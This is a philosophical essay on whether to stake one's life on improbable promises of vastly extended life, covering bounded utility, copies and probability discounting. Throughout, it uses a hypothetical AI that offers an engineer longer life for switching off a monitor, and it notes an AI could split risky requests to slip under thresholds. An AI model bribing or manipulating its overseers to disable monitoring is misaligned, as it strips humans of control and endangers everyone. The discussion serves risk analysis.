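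Bostrom reaches the same number with a different argument. He compares never launching superintelligence with launching it immediately, at some risk x that everyone dies. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if the launch went well. Launching raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player gains nothing by pulling the trigger.

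Other assumptions give quite different thresholds.

| What you stake and what you could win | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 40 years for 1,400 years that are twice as good | 1.4% |
| 40 years for 1,400 years | 2.9% |
| 40 years for 770 years | 5.2% |
| 40 years for 1,400 years, with each extra year worth somewhat less | about 7% |
| 40 years for 60 years | 67% |

The 7% figure uses a degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics. With that much risk aversion, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. The last row covers the case where the new medicine cures diseases but does not affect ageing. A gain of 20 years justifies at most a one-in-three risk of death.

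Bostrom's 97% figure is about life expectancy, and he sets aside the interests of future generations. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, remarks on this single-minded focus on people alive today. The omission matters a great deal to anyone deciding for the world, though not to a purely selfish person deciding about a private offer.

### When most of your expected life lies in the far future

Gustafsson and Kosonen ask when a person's prospects depend mainly on what happens more than a century from now. They consider someone with a life expectancy of 50 more years, the American figure at age 30. If anti-ageing medicine works for this person, they can expect to live about 93.7 of the next 100 years and about 675 years after that. If it fails, they can expect 50 more years, which Gustafsson and Kosonen assume all fall within the next century.

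Let q be the probability that the medicine works. Most of the person's expected years come after the next century if

675q > 93.7q + 50(1 − q).

For a person who stakes nothing, most of their expected life lies after the next century if q is above about 8%. At 8%, they expect 54 years after the century and about 53.5 years within it. This threshold is separate from the 2.9% above, which is the threshold for staking everything.

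Anti-ageing medicine alone cannot make the far future overwhelmingly important. Gustafsson and Kosonen take "overwhelmingly" to mean that a person's expected years of life after the next century outnumber those within it by 10,000 to 1. If the medicine were certain to work and kept the yearly risk of death at 0.13%, the risk for a 30-year-old American, the ratio would be only about 7 to 1. To reach 10,000 to 1, the yearly risk would have to be 1,300 times lower, at one in a million.

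Cryonics has the same limit, because an accident could destroy the brain after revival. But both technologies could keep a person alive until a better one is available. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention a less optimistic view of the research, on which anti-ageing treatments may have to begin very early in life and so may not help people who are already adults.

### Why astronomical numbers require copies

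A body can be in only one place, so one accident is enough to end a life. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, would remove this limit because the files could be copied. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012), Sandberg and Armstrong calculated how copying changes the risk. If each copy has a yearly risk µ of destruction, the risks are independent, and lost copies are promptly replaced, the chance of losing all N copies in one year is µ^N. At a yearly risk of 0.13% per copy, the average time until every copy is lost is as follows.

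| Number of copies | Chance of losing them all in a year | Average time until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 770 years |
| 2 | about 1 in 590,000 | 590,000 years |
| 3 | about 1 in 455 million | 455 million years |

With any fixed number of copies, death still comes eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that a person has a real chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time, as long as it grows fast enough. For example, at an annual risk of 0.13% per copy, a person could start with one copy and add another after 100 years, another after 10,000 years, and so on, multiplying the time by 100 at each step. There would be only seven copies after a trillion years, and the chance of never losing them all would be about 86%. Most of the danger would come in the first century, when there was only one copy.

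The calculation holds only if copies are lost independently. A fault in the system that replaces lost copies could destroy all of them at once, and so could the decay of all matter able to store information. Adding copies does not reduce these shared risks, which matter far more than separate losses once there are a few copies.

The copies may also survive without the person fully surviving. On one influential view, a chain of memories and other psychological links is what matters in survival. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider the possibility that this chain weakens as it gets longer. If each year preserves 99% of the psychology of the year before, the first year counts as 0.99 of a year, the second as about 0.98, and so on. The total never exceeds 99 years, even if the simulation runs forever. For the far future to outweigh the next century by 10,000 to 1, the simulation would have to keep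 99.9999% of its psychology each year.

Gustafsson and Kosonen avoid this problem by running many simulations at once. Suppose you can have one simulation of yourself that lives for four years or two that live for three years each, all equally happy. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that having two is better for you. Adding a second simulation that lives for one year shouldn't make the four-year option worse. If you then replace those two lives with two three-year lives, the first loses one year and the second gains two. If the value to you adds up in this way, a million simulations are worth a million times as much as one, and each simulation has the same reason to make more.

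A promise of astronomical value therefore depends on three conditions that a promise of medicine does not. The simulations must be conscious, your relation to them must contain what matters in survival, and you must have reason to add up their lives. Someone who thinks that survival requires the same brain will reject the second condition. Gustafsson and Kosonen find their assumptions plausible and think that even a small chance of uploading makes the far future dominate. They acknowledge that this reasoning may look fanatical, but reply that people who depart from expected utility are open to money pumps.

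### Three conditions on an AI's promise

When an AI asks the engineer to switch off a monitor in exchange for a longer life, it will deliver only if three conditions hold: it wins power, it can then extend the engineer's life, and it keeps its promise. Let w, t and k be the probabilities of these conditions, each given the ones before it. The chance of delivery is w × t × k.

Some experts no longer think that w is small for AI systems as a group. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge and people would be powerless to stop them. He put the chance at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that government action would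 lower it. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said an AI working against human control could recruit human allies. An offer like the one to the engineer would be one way to do that.

These are one well-informed person's judgements about an unprecedented situation, and they concern takeover by any AI systems. The engineer needs to know whether this particular model, or a successor that would keep its promises, will be among the systems that take over. If ten rival systems were equally likely to be the one that took over, a 50% chance of takeover would give each a 5% chance.

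The second probability, t, may be fairly high. Bostrom expects superintelligence to produce powerful rejuvenation therapies, and Häggström agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if people build an aligned one. An AI with other goals might have the same technical ability. Neither Bostrom nor Häggström gives a number for t. The engineer could also die before the treatment was ready.

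The third probability, k, is the hardest to estimate, and there are strong reasons to think it is low. The table shows how high k would have to be if t is 90% and the prize is 1,400 years.

| Chance that this AI wins | Lowest k that justifies staking 40 years | Lowest k that justifies staking 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 32% | 4% |
| 5% | 63% | 8% |

If the AI is one of ten equal rivals, the engineer would have to trust it more than most people trust a stranger before risking their whole life. Risking a career worth five happy years would take much less trust. On these figures, a selfish engineer who put k at 10% would have reason to risk the career, without relying on any tiny probability.

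### Only the difference you make counts

A high chance of takeover does not by itself make the offer a good one. Elliott Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) illustrates this with an example in which God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger says he can make the coin land heads in return for your wallet, and that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50%. Thornley answers that it is still a mugging, because paying has only a minuscule chance of changing the result.

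Thornley thinks that people who work to prevent an AI catastrophe each have a high enough chance of making a difference that the objection does not apply to them. The same test applies to the engineer, who should compare the chance of a long life after accepting with the chance after refusing. If the AI would extend everyone's life or nobody's, the engineer gains no reward by helping it, however likely it is to win.

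Refusing can also leave a person with more or less than 40 years. Suppose the AI has an even chance of winning whatever the engineer does, and would kill everyone who had refused to help. Refusing then gives the engineer 20 years on average, and the break-even probability falls from 2.9% to 1.4%. Suppose instead that people may keep control of advanced AI and use it to cure ageing, which gives the engineer a 10% chance of 1,400 years without any deal. If accepting would forfeit that chance, the break-even probability rises to about 12.6%, so an engineer who ignores that chance will overrate the offer.

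One reply to Thornley is that many tiny contributions can add up to a large and nearly certain effect. People who each reduce the risk of catastrophe slightly are not being mugged if together they reduce it a lot. This defence is less useful to the engineer, because the reward is private, while the damage to human control adds up as more engineers accept such offers.

The table below sorts the offers by size and probability. The 8% for anti-ageing medicine is Gustafsson and Kosonen's threshold, the 5% for cryonics is the reader's estimate, and the chances for the two AI offers are only illustrative. For medicine and cryonics, the main dispute is about the facts. The AI's offer to stop ageing is unlikely to come true and could justify giving up a year of life, but not 40. A similar offer with backup copies is worth 455 expected years at one chance in a million, so an expected-value reasoner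 would stake a whole life on it.

| Offer | Promised life in years | Chance of delivery | Expected years | Kind of offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ageing medicine | 770 | 8% | about 62 | Ordinary gamble |
| Cryonics | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | Ordinary gamble |
| An AI stops ageing | 1,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | Long shot |
| An AI maintains three backup copies | 455 million | 1 in a million | 455 | Borderline |
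| The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue | 2.7 quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion | about 0.27 | Mugging |
| The devil's last ticket | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 | about 10^49,978 | Mugging |

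## The case that more life has a limited value

In the last table, a person's ten-thousandth year counts as much as the first, which is why the devil's last ticket comes out so far ahead. If the value of later years shrinks fast enough, even an endless life has a finite value. Later years might be worth less because people would get bored or slowly turn into someone else, or because they care less about the distant future than the near one.

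### Boredom

The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *The Makropulos case* (2009), the online edition of an essay from 1973, that it is good that people are not immortal, because a life without death would be meaningless. The title comes from an opera by Janáček. Its heroine, a celebrated singer, takes an elixir that gives her 300 years of life. She loses all interest in living and refuses a second dose that would give her 300 more.

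Williams starts from what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to travel the world is one. Wanting to eat when you are hungry is not, because it matters only if you are going to be alive anyway. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Someone with no categorical desires left will be permanently bored and have no reason to go on.
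2. Any categorical desire runs out in a finite time, because the person either fulfils it or loses interest.
3. Each person can take a real interest in only a finite number of things.
4. Anyone who lives forever will therefore run out of reasons to live.

On Gorman's reading, a person's character and history limit what they can care about, even if the world contains endless things to do. An immortal who took up the trumpet only to avoid boredom would have no more real interest in it than an air passenger has in finding the right seat.

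Aaron Smuts objects that people replace old desires with new ones throughout their lives, and could go on doing so. John Martin Fischer points out that spells of boredom do not spoil an ordinary life, so they need not spoil an endless one. The philosopher Larry Temkin worries that a very long life would get dull, because he has grown tired of his favourite rock records. Gustafsson and Kosonen similarly suggest that he try some new music.

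Gorman replies that Williams feared reaching a point after which nothing could ever hold the person's interest again, which is worse than a dull spell. But Gorman also doubts step 2, because some people may have pursuits they could never exhaust. That leaves the weaker conclusion that a few people might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

An expected-value reasoner might make that bet anyway. If you think there is a 1% chance that you would never tire of life, and you count every good year equally, a promise of a billion years is still worth at least ten million years to you. Boredom firmly limits the value of the offer only if you are certain to get bored. If you knew that you would tire of life after 300 years and could end it then, the break-even probability for staking 40 years would be 40/300, or about 13%, however many years were promised.

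### Becoming someone else

Even a life that never grew dull might stop being yours in the way that matters, if survival depends on a chain of memories and other psychological links. Gustafsson and Kosonen find it natural to multiply the strengths of the links, which would make a long chain weaker than a short one.

Suppose each year keeps a share w of the psychology of the year before, and every year has well-being u. Next year then counts for uw, the year after for uw^2, and so on. An endless life is worth

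uw + uw^2 + uw^3 + … = uw/(1 − w).

If each year is worth 99% as much as the year before (w = 99%), an endless life is worth 0.99u/0.01, or 99 good years, where u is the value of one good year. The same discount applies to the years you stake, so the next 40 years are worth about 33 good years, and the break-even probability for staking them is 33/99, or about one in three.

| Psychology kept each year | Worth of an endless life | Break-even probability for staking the next 40 years |
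|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 years | 99% |
| 99% | 99 years | 33% |
| 99.9% | 999 years | 3.9% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 years | 0.4% |

Keeping 99% a year leaves only 37% after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. All later years together add little more than half as much value as the first century.

Gustafsson and Kosonen suspect that an uploaded mind would gradually let go of its old memories, but they do not estimate how fast. Each year's self has a reason to want next year's self to remember it, but no similar reason to want next year's self to remember earlier selves. Old memories also take up storage that could hold more useful knowledge.

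The ceiling disappears if life improves fast enough to offset the fading. With 99% retention each year, that takes an improvement of just over 1% a year. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that new technology might keep raising well-being. But at that rate, a year of life 1,000 years from now would have to be about 23,000 times as good as a year today. The ceiling also doesn't apply for people who think that survival depends on keeping the same brain or the same stream of consciousness, since neither has to weaken with time.

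### Discounting the future

Some people care less about a later year simply because it is later, which economists call pure time preference. Sidgwick, Ramsey, Rawls and Parfit objected to it. Gustafsson and Kosonen think discounting for weaker psychological links is easier to defend, because it depends on real changes in a person. Suppose you know on Monday that you will lose many of your memories on Thursday. You can reasonably care more on Monday about your well-being on Wednesday than you will on Wednesday about your well-being on Friday. A constant discount rate would discount both equally, because each is two days ahead.

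Bostrom includes time preference in his models because decision-makers sometimes have it. If the yearly risk of death is m and the discount rate is r, the expected value of a life is 1/(m + r) years. The risk m is 1/40 for a life expectancy of 40 years and 1/1,400 for one of 1,400 years. The table uses his low, medium and high discount rates.

| Discount rate | Worth of a 40-year expectation | Worth of a 1,400-year expectation | Break-even probability |
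|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 1,400 years | 2.9% |
| 1.5% | 25 years | 64 years | 39% |
| 3% | 18 years | 33 years | 56% |
| 5% | 13 years | 20 years | 68% |

At a 3% discount rate, ending ageing would less than double the value of a person's remaining life. Someone who would stake everything on a 3% chance of success without discounting should require a chance above 50% with it. Removing every other cause of death as well would lower that threshold only to about 55%.

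But discounting protects only against promises of a longer life, not a better one. If the new life were twice as good as the present one, the break-even probability at a 3% discount rate would fall from 56% to 28%. A promise could also speed life up. An uploaded mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain would live through 1,400 years in about 17 months, so a discount on calendar time would barely reduce the value of those years.

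### Bostrom on the value of extra years

Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less than the last, even without discounting. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them at once on tails. People might refuse even if heads also paid $10,000.

Bostrom's main model, which gives the 7% break-even probability mentioned earlier, values x years at x^0.74. This curve flattens but has no ceiling. For someone who values all years equally, a one-in-a-million chance justifies staking 40 years once the promised lifespan exceeds 40 million years. On Bostrom's curve, the lifespan has to exceed about 5 billion years, which a mugger can promise just as easily. In his own calculations, Bostrom discounts the years before applying the curve, which keeps their total finite.

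As a check, Bostrom tries an exponential curve, which does have a ceiling. He reaches broadly similar conclusions about when to launch superintelligence, but he prefers the curve without a ceiling because it usually fits people's stated preferences better. Those preferences are weak evidence about offers of endless life, since data on ordinary medical choices can't show how much anyone should value a ten-thousandth year.

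Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, which sets a much lower ceiling: about 70 years fill a life, and further years add little. He suspects that people find it plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, all of which a cure for ageing might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life stays valuable after 70, but it is compatible with a ceiling at several hundred years.

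### A ceiling in numbers

A simple bounded utility function shows how a ceiling changes the engineer's decision. Let the value of living T more years be

U(T) = 1 − exp(−T/100).

On this curve, 40 years of life are worth 0.33, 100 years 0.63, and 1,400 years more than 0.999. No length of life is worth more than 1. The curve belongs to the exponential family that Bostrom uses as a check, and it almost exactly matches the value of a life in which a person keeps 99% of their psychology each year.

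Suppose the engineer is certain to live another 40 years and stakes them all on a probability p of endless life. Refusing is worth 0.33, and accepting is worth p × 1. The engineer should therefore refuse if p is below about 33%, whatever the AI promises.

If the engineer stakes s years and the promise fails, 40 − s years remain. The break-even probability, at which accepting and refusing are equally good, is 1 − exp(−s/100). The table compares this with the earlier calculation, in which every year counted equally and the AI promised a million of them. The table assumes that five dollars are worth one happy hour.

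| What the engineer stakes | Break-even with no ceiling, for a million years | Break-even with the ceiling, for endless life |
|---|---|---|
| Five dollars, worth 1 happy hour | about 1 in 8.8 billion | about 1 in 880,000 |
| A sum worth 1 happy day | about 1 in 365 million | about 1 in 36,500 |
| A career worth 5 happy years | 1 in 200,000 | 4.9% |
| All 40 remaining years | 1 in 25,000 | 33% |

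Promising a billion years would divide the figures in the middle column by a thousand and leave the last column unchanged. The ceiling therefore protects the engineer's life and career well, but small sums less well. A stranger can still get five dollars from the engineer by offering a one-in-500,000 chance of a few thousand years, though Bostrom's mugger, whose offer has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance, would get nothing.

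The lower the bound on utility, the more it protects the engineer. Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that a person with bounded utility can still fall for such an offer if the bound is high enough. If the 100 in the formula were a million, the engineer would again stake all 40 years at odds of 1 in 25,000.

### The costs of timidity

Kosonen explains that bounded utility is the orthodox view in decision theory because the standard axioms of expected utility require it. One of these axioms is continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, must be worse than B. If utility is unbounded, a gamble like the St. Petersburg game can have infinite expected utility. If A is such a gamble, even the smallest chance of it is better than B, which violates continuity.

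But a ceiling makes a person timid, in the sense that a tiny loss of probability can outweigh any gain in lifespan. Someone with the utility function above would accept the devil's first three trades, which would give them a 99.7% chance of living 1,000 years. They would then refuse a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years, even if the devil raised the offer to a trillion years.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example that involves no small probabilities at all. A fair coin decides the outcome of two options.

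| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years are already close enough to the ceiling, A is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years. With the function above, those years add less than 10^(−43,000,000) to the value of heads. Beckstead and Thomas find this degree of risk aversion implausible. The extra second also outweighs all the years after about the first 2,200 with this function, so someone who defends choosing A by saying that ten billion years are as much as anyone could want would have to say the same of about 2,200 years.

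Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity by improving a gamble one step at a time. The gamble might start as a raffle that gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new mechanism would save 10,000 lives in 99% of wins, but fail in the other 1% and save only 999. That seems clearly better. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one life from the smaller. After 1,000 steps, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and save nobody if the mechanism fails. A timid person who prefers the original raffle must think that, at some step, losing one life in the rare failure outweighed a tenfold gain that was 99 times as likely. The same argument works if the numbers are years of one person's life.

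A ceiling can also make long shots attractive. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that its past was good. If the total value of the world has a ceiling, a good past puts the world close to it, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and helps them only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. In a single life, similar reasoning looks more like ordinary insurance, since a person who almost certainly has 10,000 years ahead can sensibly worry most about the small chance of losing them.

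Kosonen finds bounded utilities more troubling in ethics than in decision theory. It seems odd that a happy life should matter less because many other happy lives already exist. Kosonen also shows that a bounded decision theory, combined with the view that total well-being is what matters, sometimes recommends options that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose two people each count every year equally and must choose between 40 certain years and an even chance of 100 years or immediate death. Each would value the gamble at 50 years. But a planner who applied the function above to their combined years would value the gamble at 0.43 and the safe option at 0.55, and so would choose the safe option, which both people consider worse.

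This objection has little force against someone who limits the value of their own life but not the value of other people's lives. That person can turn down offers of survival, but is still vulnerable to Yudkowsky's original mugger, who threatens 3^^^^3 other people. Resisting threats of endless suffering also requires a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, because further years of misery do not seem to become less bad.

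### Many copies of one person

Boredom, fading and discounting all reduce the value of years that come late in a long life. If a person were copied, the copies could live many of those years at the same time. A million copies could each live for a century, which is too short for the boredom Williams describes to set in. Each copy would closely resemble the original person, and the copies could live soon enough that discounting would reduce the value of their years only slightly.

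Whether this helps you depends on how to value lives after a person splits. On the total view, which Gustafsson and Kosonen favour, you add the well-being of every copy, giving less weight to those with a weaker connection to you. On the average view, splitting into two copies is like tossing a coin over which copy you will be, so a million equally good copies are worth no more than one.

Gustafsson and Kosonen object that, on the average view, adding one bad life can be better for you than adding two mildly good ones. Three copies with lifetime well-being of 13, 1 and 1 have an average of 5, while two copies with 13 and −1 have an average of 6. On the total view, enough copies with lives barely worth living are better for you than any given number with excellent lives. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this unwelcome result.

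On the total view, each copy has the same reason as the original person to make more copies, so Gustafsson and Kosonen expect the number of copies to explode. They think this growth would outweigh the fading connection to the original. With 99% retention, the number of copies has to grow by only about 1% a year, doubling roughly every 69 years, for the whole series to have unlimited value.

The explosion would also increase the demand for computing power and make everyone's copies compete. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that copies of different people could merge and split at regular intervals, so that their interests would largely coincide. Merging copies would become a single mind that remembers all of their lives, though merging may be harder than splitting.

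At 99% retention, a promise of a million endless lives could be worth 99 million years to the engineer, even without further copying. The 40 years at stake are worth about 33 years, so the break-even probability falls from 33% to about 1 in 3 million. A ceiling on the combined value of all the copies would prevent this, but the engineer could no longer justify that ceiling by citing boredom, fading or impatience.

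Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that a copy continues the person only as they were when the scan was made. On their view, an engineer who is scanned today and lives for another 30 years would not survive in copies that the AI makes from the old scan after the engineer's death.

An engineer who is unsure about the total view could multiply the value it assigns by the probability that it is correct. On the total view, a million endless lives are worth 99 million years, so even a 1% probability would seem to make them worth nearly a million. But Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that the total and average views have no common unit of value, so it is unclear how to weigh those 99 million years against the average view's 99.

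## The case for ignoring very small chances

Probability discounting means ignoring every chance below some threshold and maximising expected value with the rest. Someone who does this can refuse to trade their wallet for a promise whose chance of being kept is below the threshold, without putting a ceiling on the value of life. They can still value every extra year equally and add up the lives of a million copies.

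### From Nicolas Bernoulli to Monton

Nicolas Bernoulli, who devised the St. Petersburg game, was also the first to suggest resolving its paradox by ignoring very small chances. In a passage that Kosonen quotes, he wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expected value. If we ignore any chance below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 prizes count. Each adds 1 to the expected value, so the game is worth about 13.

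The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a chance at 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet set it at 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody would worry about it.

Bradley Monton sets his threshold far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row. He thinks people may choose different thresholds, within reason. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that in some situations people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" needlessly.

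*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on LessWrong, quantifies a similar worry. If you accepted one offer every second for 60 years, each with a 1-in-10^21 chance of success, you would accept about 1.9 billion offers, and the chance that none of them succeeded would be 99.9999999998%.

One way to choose a threshold is to estimate how many long shots you will meet in your life, and ignore them if it is almost certain that none would succeed. Someone who expected one a day for 60 years, and was content to ignore a 1% chance that any would succeed, would set the threshold at about 1 in 2.2 million.

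Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that we sometimes have good reasons to round very small probabilities down to zero. Kosonen discusses a related proposal to ignore whatever you know will not happen. Most people would say they know that Bostrom's mugger will not keep his promise. But new evidence can destroy such knowledge. For example, you may know that you haven't guessed all seven numbers in a lottery, but no longer know it once you learn that you got five right.

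Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rational people may ignore tiny chances but don't have to. He reasoned that choosing is a practical activity, so rationality can't demand infinite precision. He was mainly concerned with games that have infinitely many possible results. When the number of results is finite, he allows the threshold to be set below every probability that matters. The engineer's choice has only a few possible results, so Smith's argument may give no protection against the AI's offer.

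### The engineer's threshold

The three thresholds give different advice about the offers in earlier sections.

| Offer | Chance of delivery | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI stops ageing | 1 in 1,000 | Count | Count | Count |
| The engineer's more pessimistic estimate | 1 in 100,000 | Ignore | Count | Count |
| An AI maintains three backup copies | 1 in a million | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
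| The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| The devil's last ticket | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |

With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, an engineer who puts the chance of delivery at 1 in 100,000 can refuse no matter how many years the AI promises. The AI then has to make delivery seem more likely. If it persuades the engineer that the chance is just above 1 in 10,000, a promise of 400,000 years outweighs the 40 years at stake. Kosonen points out that people who want to ignore tiny probabilities end up caring a great deal about tiny changes in them. They could make the cutoff less abrupt by giving reduced weight to chances just above the threshold, but a larger promise would make up for the reduction.

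A person who ignores very small chances may also still accept many of the devil's trades. With Buffon's threshold, the person accepts 9,205 and is left with about a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving the night. With Monton's threshold, the person accepts 35,214 and almost certainly dies. Kosonen doubts that any threshold rules out all the objectionable gambles and only those. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each flight would see no reason for pilots to rehearse engine failures.

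Ignoring very small chances means ignoring small chances of harm as well as of reward. Suppose that switching off the monitor has a 1-in-20,000 chance of letting the AI kill everyone. An engineer who uses Buffon's threshold ignores that chance too, and may switch off the monitor for a trivial but certain reward. If a thousand engineers do this and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 5%.

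Kosonen illustrates the problem with the example of someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. If we ignore each person's risk separately, the shot looks good for everyone.

In another of Kosonen's cases, many defence systems could stop an asteroid, each with a tiny chance of success. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. The operators could instead ask whether they have a reasonable chance of succeeding together. But then what one operator should do depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and nobody can influence them.

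### How to divide the outcomes

A threshold also makes decisions depend on how someone packages an offer. Suppose your threshold is 1 in 1,000, and a lottery with 5,000 tickets has one prize of a thousand extra years of life. A seller offers you ten tickets, one at a time, for a month of your life each. Each ticket has a 1-in-5,000 chance of winning, so you refuse all ten. The seller then offers all ten as a bundle for ten months. The bundle has a 1-in-500 chance of winning and is worth two expected years, so you accept.

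An AI could use this in reverse by splitting a request that has a 1-in-500 chance of causing a disaster into ten smaller requests, each with a 1-in-5,000 chance. The engineer would ignore the danger every time. Smith and Monton reply that people should judge relevantly similar choices together. That deals with the tickets, but people still need a way to decide which choices are relevantly similar.

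The same difficulty arises within a single offer. Suppose the AI could extend the engineer's life by any of ten methods, each with a 1-in-5,000 chance of being the one that works. If the engineer treats each method as a separate outcome, all ten fall below the threshold and are ignored. Any outcome of any choice falls below the threshold if it is described in enough detail.

Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as the same if the person has no preference between them. Ten ways of living exactly 1,400 years would then count as one outcome. But most people would prefer 1,401 years to 1,400, so those would still be separate outcomes, and the chance of living any exact length of time may be tiny.

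Ignoring unlikely outcomes one by one can make a person choose the worse of two gambles. In one of Kosonen's examples, the threshold for ignoring an outcome is 3%.

| | Nothing | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| Gamble B | 49% | 49% | 2% |

Gamble B is Gamble A with a 1% chance of $10 upgraded to $100, so it is clearly better. But the chance of $100 falls below the threshold in both. Once we drop it and rescale the other probabilities so they add up to 100%, A is worth $5.05 and B only $5.

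Tail discounting, which Kosonen credits to Beckstead and Thomas, avoids this mistake. It ranks the possible results from worst to best and cuts the same small amount of probability off each end. Whether a very good result is ignored then depends on the chance of doing at least that well, so slightly different lifespans no longer count as separate small chances. In the example, the two gambles tie after the cuts, and B is preferred because its full expected value is higher.

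Tail discounting protects the engineer less if they already have some hope of a long life. If they already have a 10% chance of living 1,400 years because people may keep control of AI, a lifespan of that length is not in the tail. When the AI offers to raise that chance by one in a million, the engineer has to count the whole increase. Other versions avoid this by discounting gains and losses relative to what the engineer has now, but they sometimes require choosing a gamble that is less likely than the alternative to reach every level of value.

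Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every precise method of this kind leads either to verdicts much like the reckless ones or to circular preferences. In one of Kosonen's examples of how circular preferences can arise, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and you ignore any event with a probability below 2%.

- Gamble A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and nothing otherwise.
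- Gamble B pays $10 whatever the number.
- Gamble C pays $1,000 on a 1, and $1 otherwise.

You prefer A to B because a 2% chance of $1,000 is worth $20. You prefer B to C because you ignore the 1% chance on which C does better. But you also prefer C to A, because you ignore the possibility of a 2, where A pays far more, and consider only that C pays a dollar on the other 98 numbers.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) raises the further problem that ruling out an event changes every other choice that depends on it. For example, an engineer who gives no weight to the possibility that the AI will keep its word would not bet a penny on it at any odds.

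### A money pump against discounting

Like people who give up transitivity, discounters are open to money pumps, which are series of losing trades. Kosonen considers one of these money pumps an especially serious challenge to probability discounting. In the version below, you ignore any chance below 2%.

1. You hold a gamble that has a 98% chance of paying $1. The other 2% of the time, you must toss a coin that pays $1 on heads and costs you $1,000,000 on tails.
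2. A dealer tells you that if you end up facing the coin toss, you may walk away for free with nothing. You know that you would, because a 50% chance of losing a million dollars is far above your threshold.
3. If you do nothing now, you therefore expect a 98% chance of $1 and nothing otherwise. This is worth 98 cents.
4. For half a cent, the dealer will withdraw the offer to let you walk away. You would then have a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing a million. You ignore the 1%, so this is worth about 98.5 cents after the fee.
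5. You pay. But you could have had the same gamble for free by refusing to pay and then choosing to toss the coin.

You have paid the dealer to remove your option of skipping a coin toss that you would be desperate to avoid. This happens because you prefer getting nothing to taking the coin toss, but when each is only a 2% chance within a larger gamble, you prefer the gamble with the coin toss. This reversal breaks the axiom of independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which is better. The reversal would remain if the possible loss were a billion dollars or any larger amount.

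One reply is to make each decision without considering what you will do later. You would then refuse to pay the half cent, and walk away if you faced the coin toss. But the dealer can reverse the trades. You start with a 98% chance of $1 and nothing otherwise, and pay half a cent to trade it for the gamble that includes the coin toss. If you then face the toss, you walk away, so you end up where you started but with half a cent less.

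You could also choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. The best plan is to refuse the fee and, if you then face the coin toss, to go through with it. This beats the dealer, but there is a 2% chance that you will have to risk a million dollars for the sake of one dollar when you could walk away. Defenders of resolute choice say a good plan can justify a step that would be foolish on its own. Kosonen thinks no plan could justify this step, since the dealer could make the loss as large as he liked and almost certain once you faced the toss. A discounter who rejects resolute choice has a similar problem, because they would still commit themselves to the coin toss in advance if given the chance.

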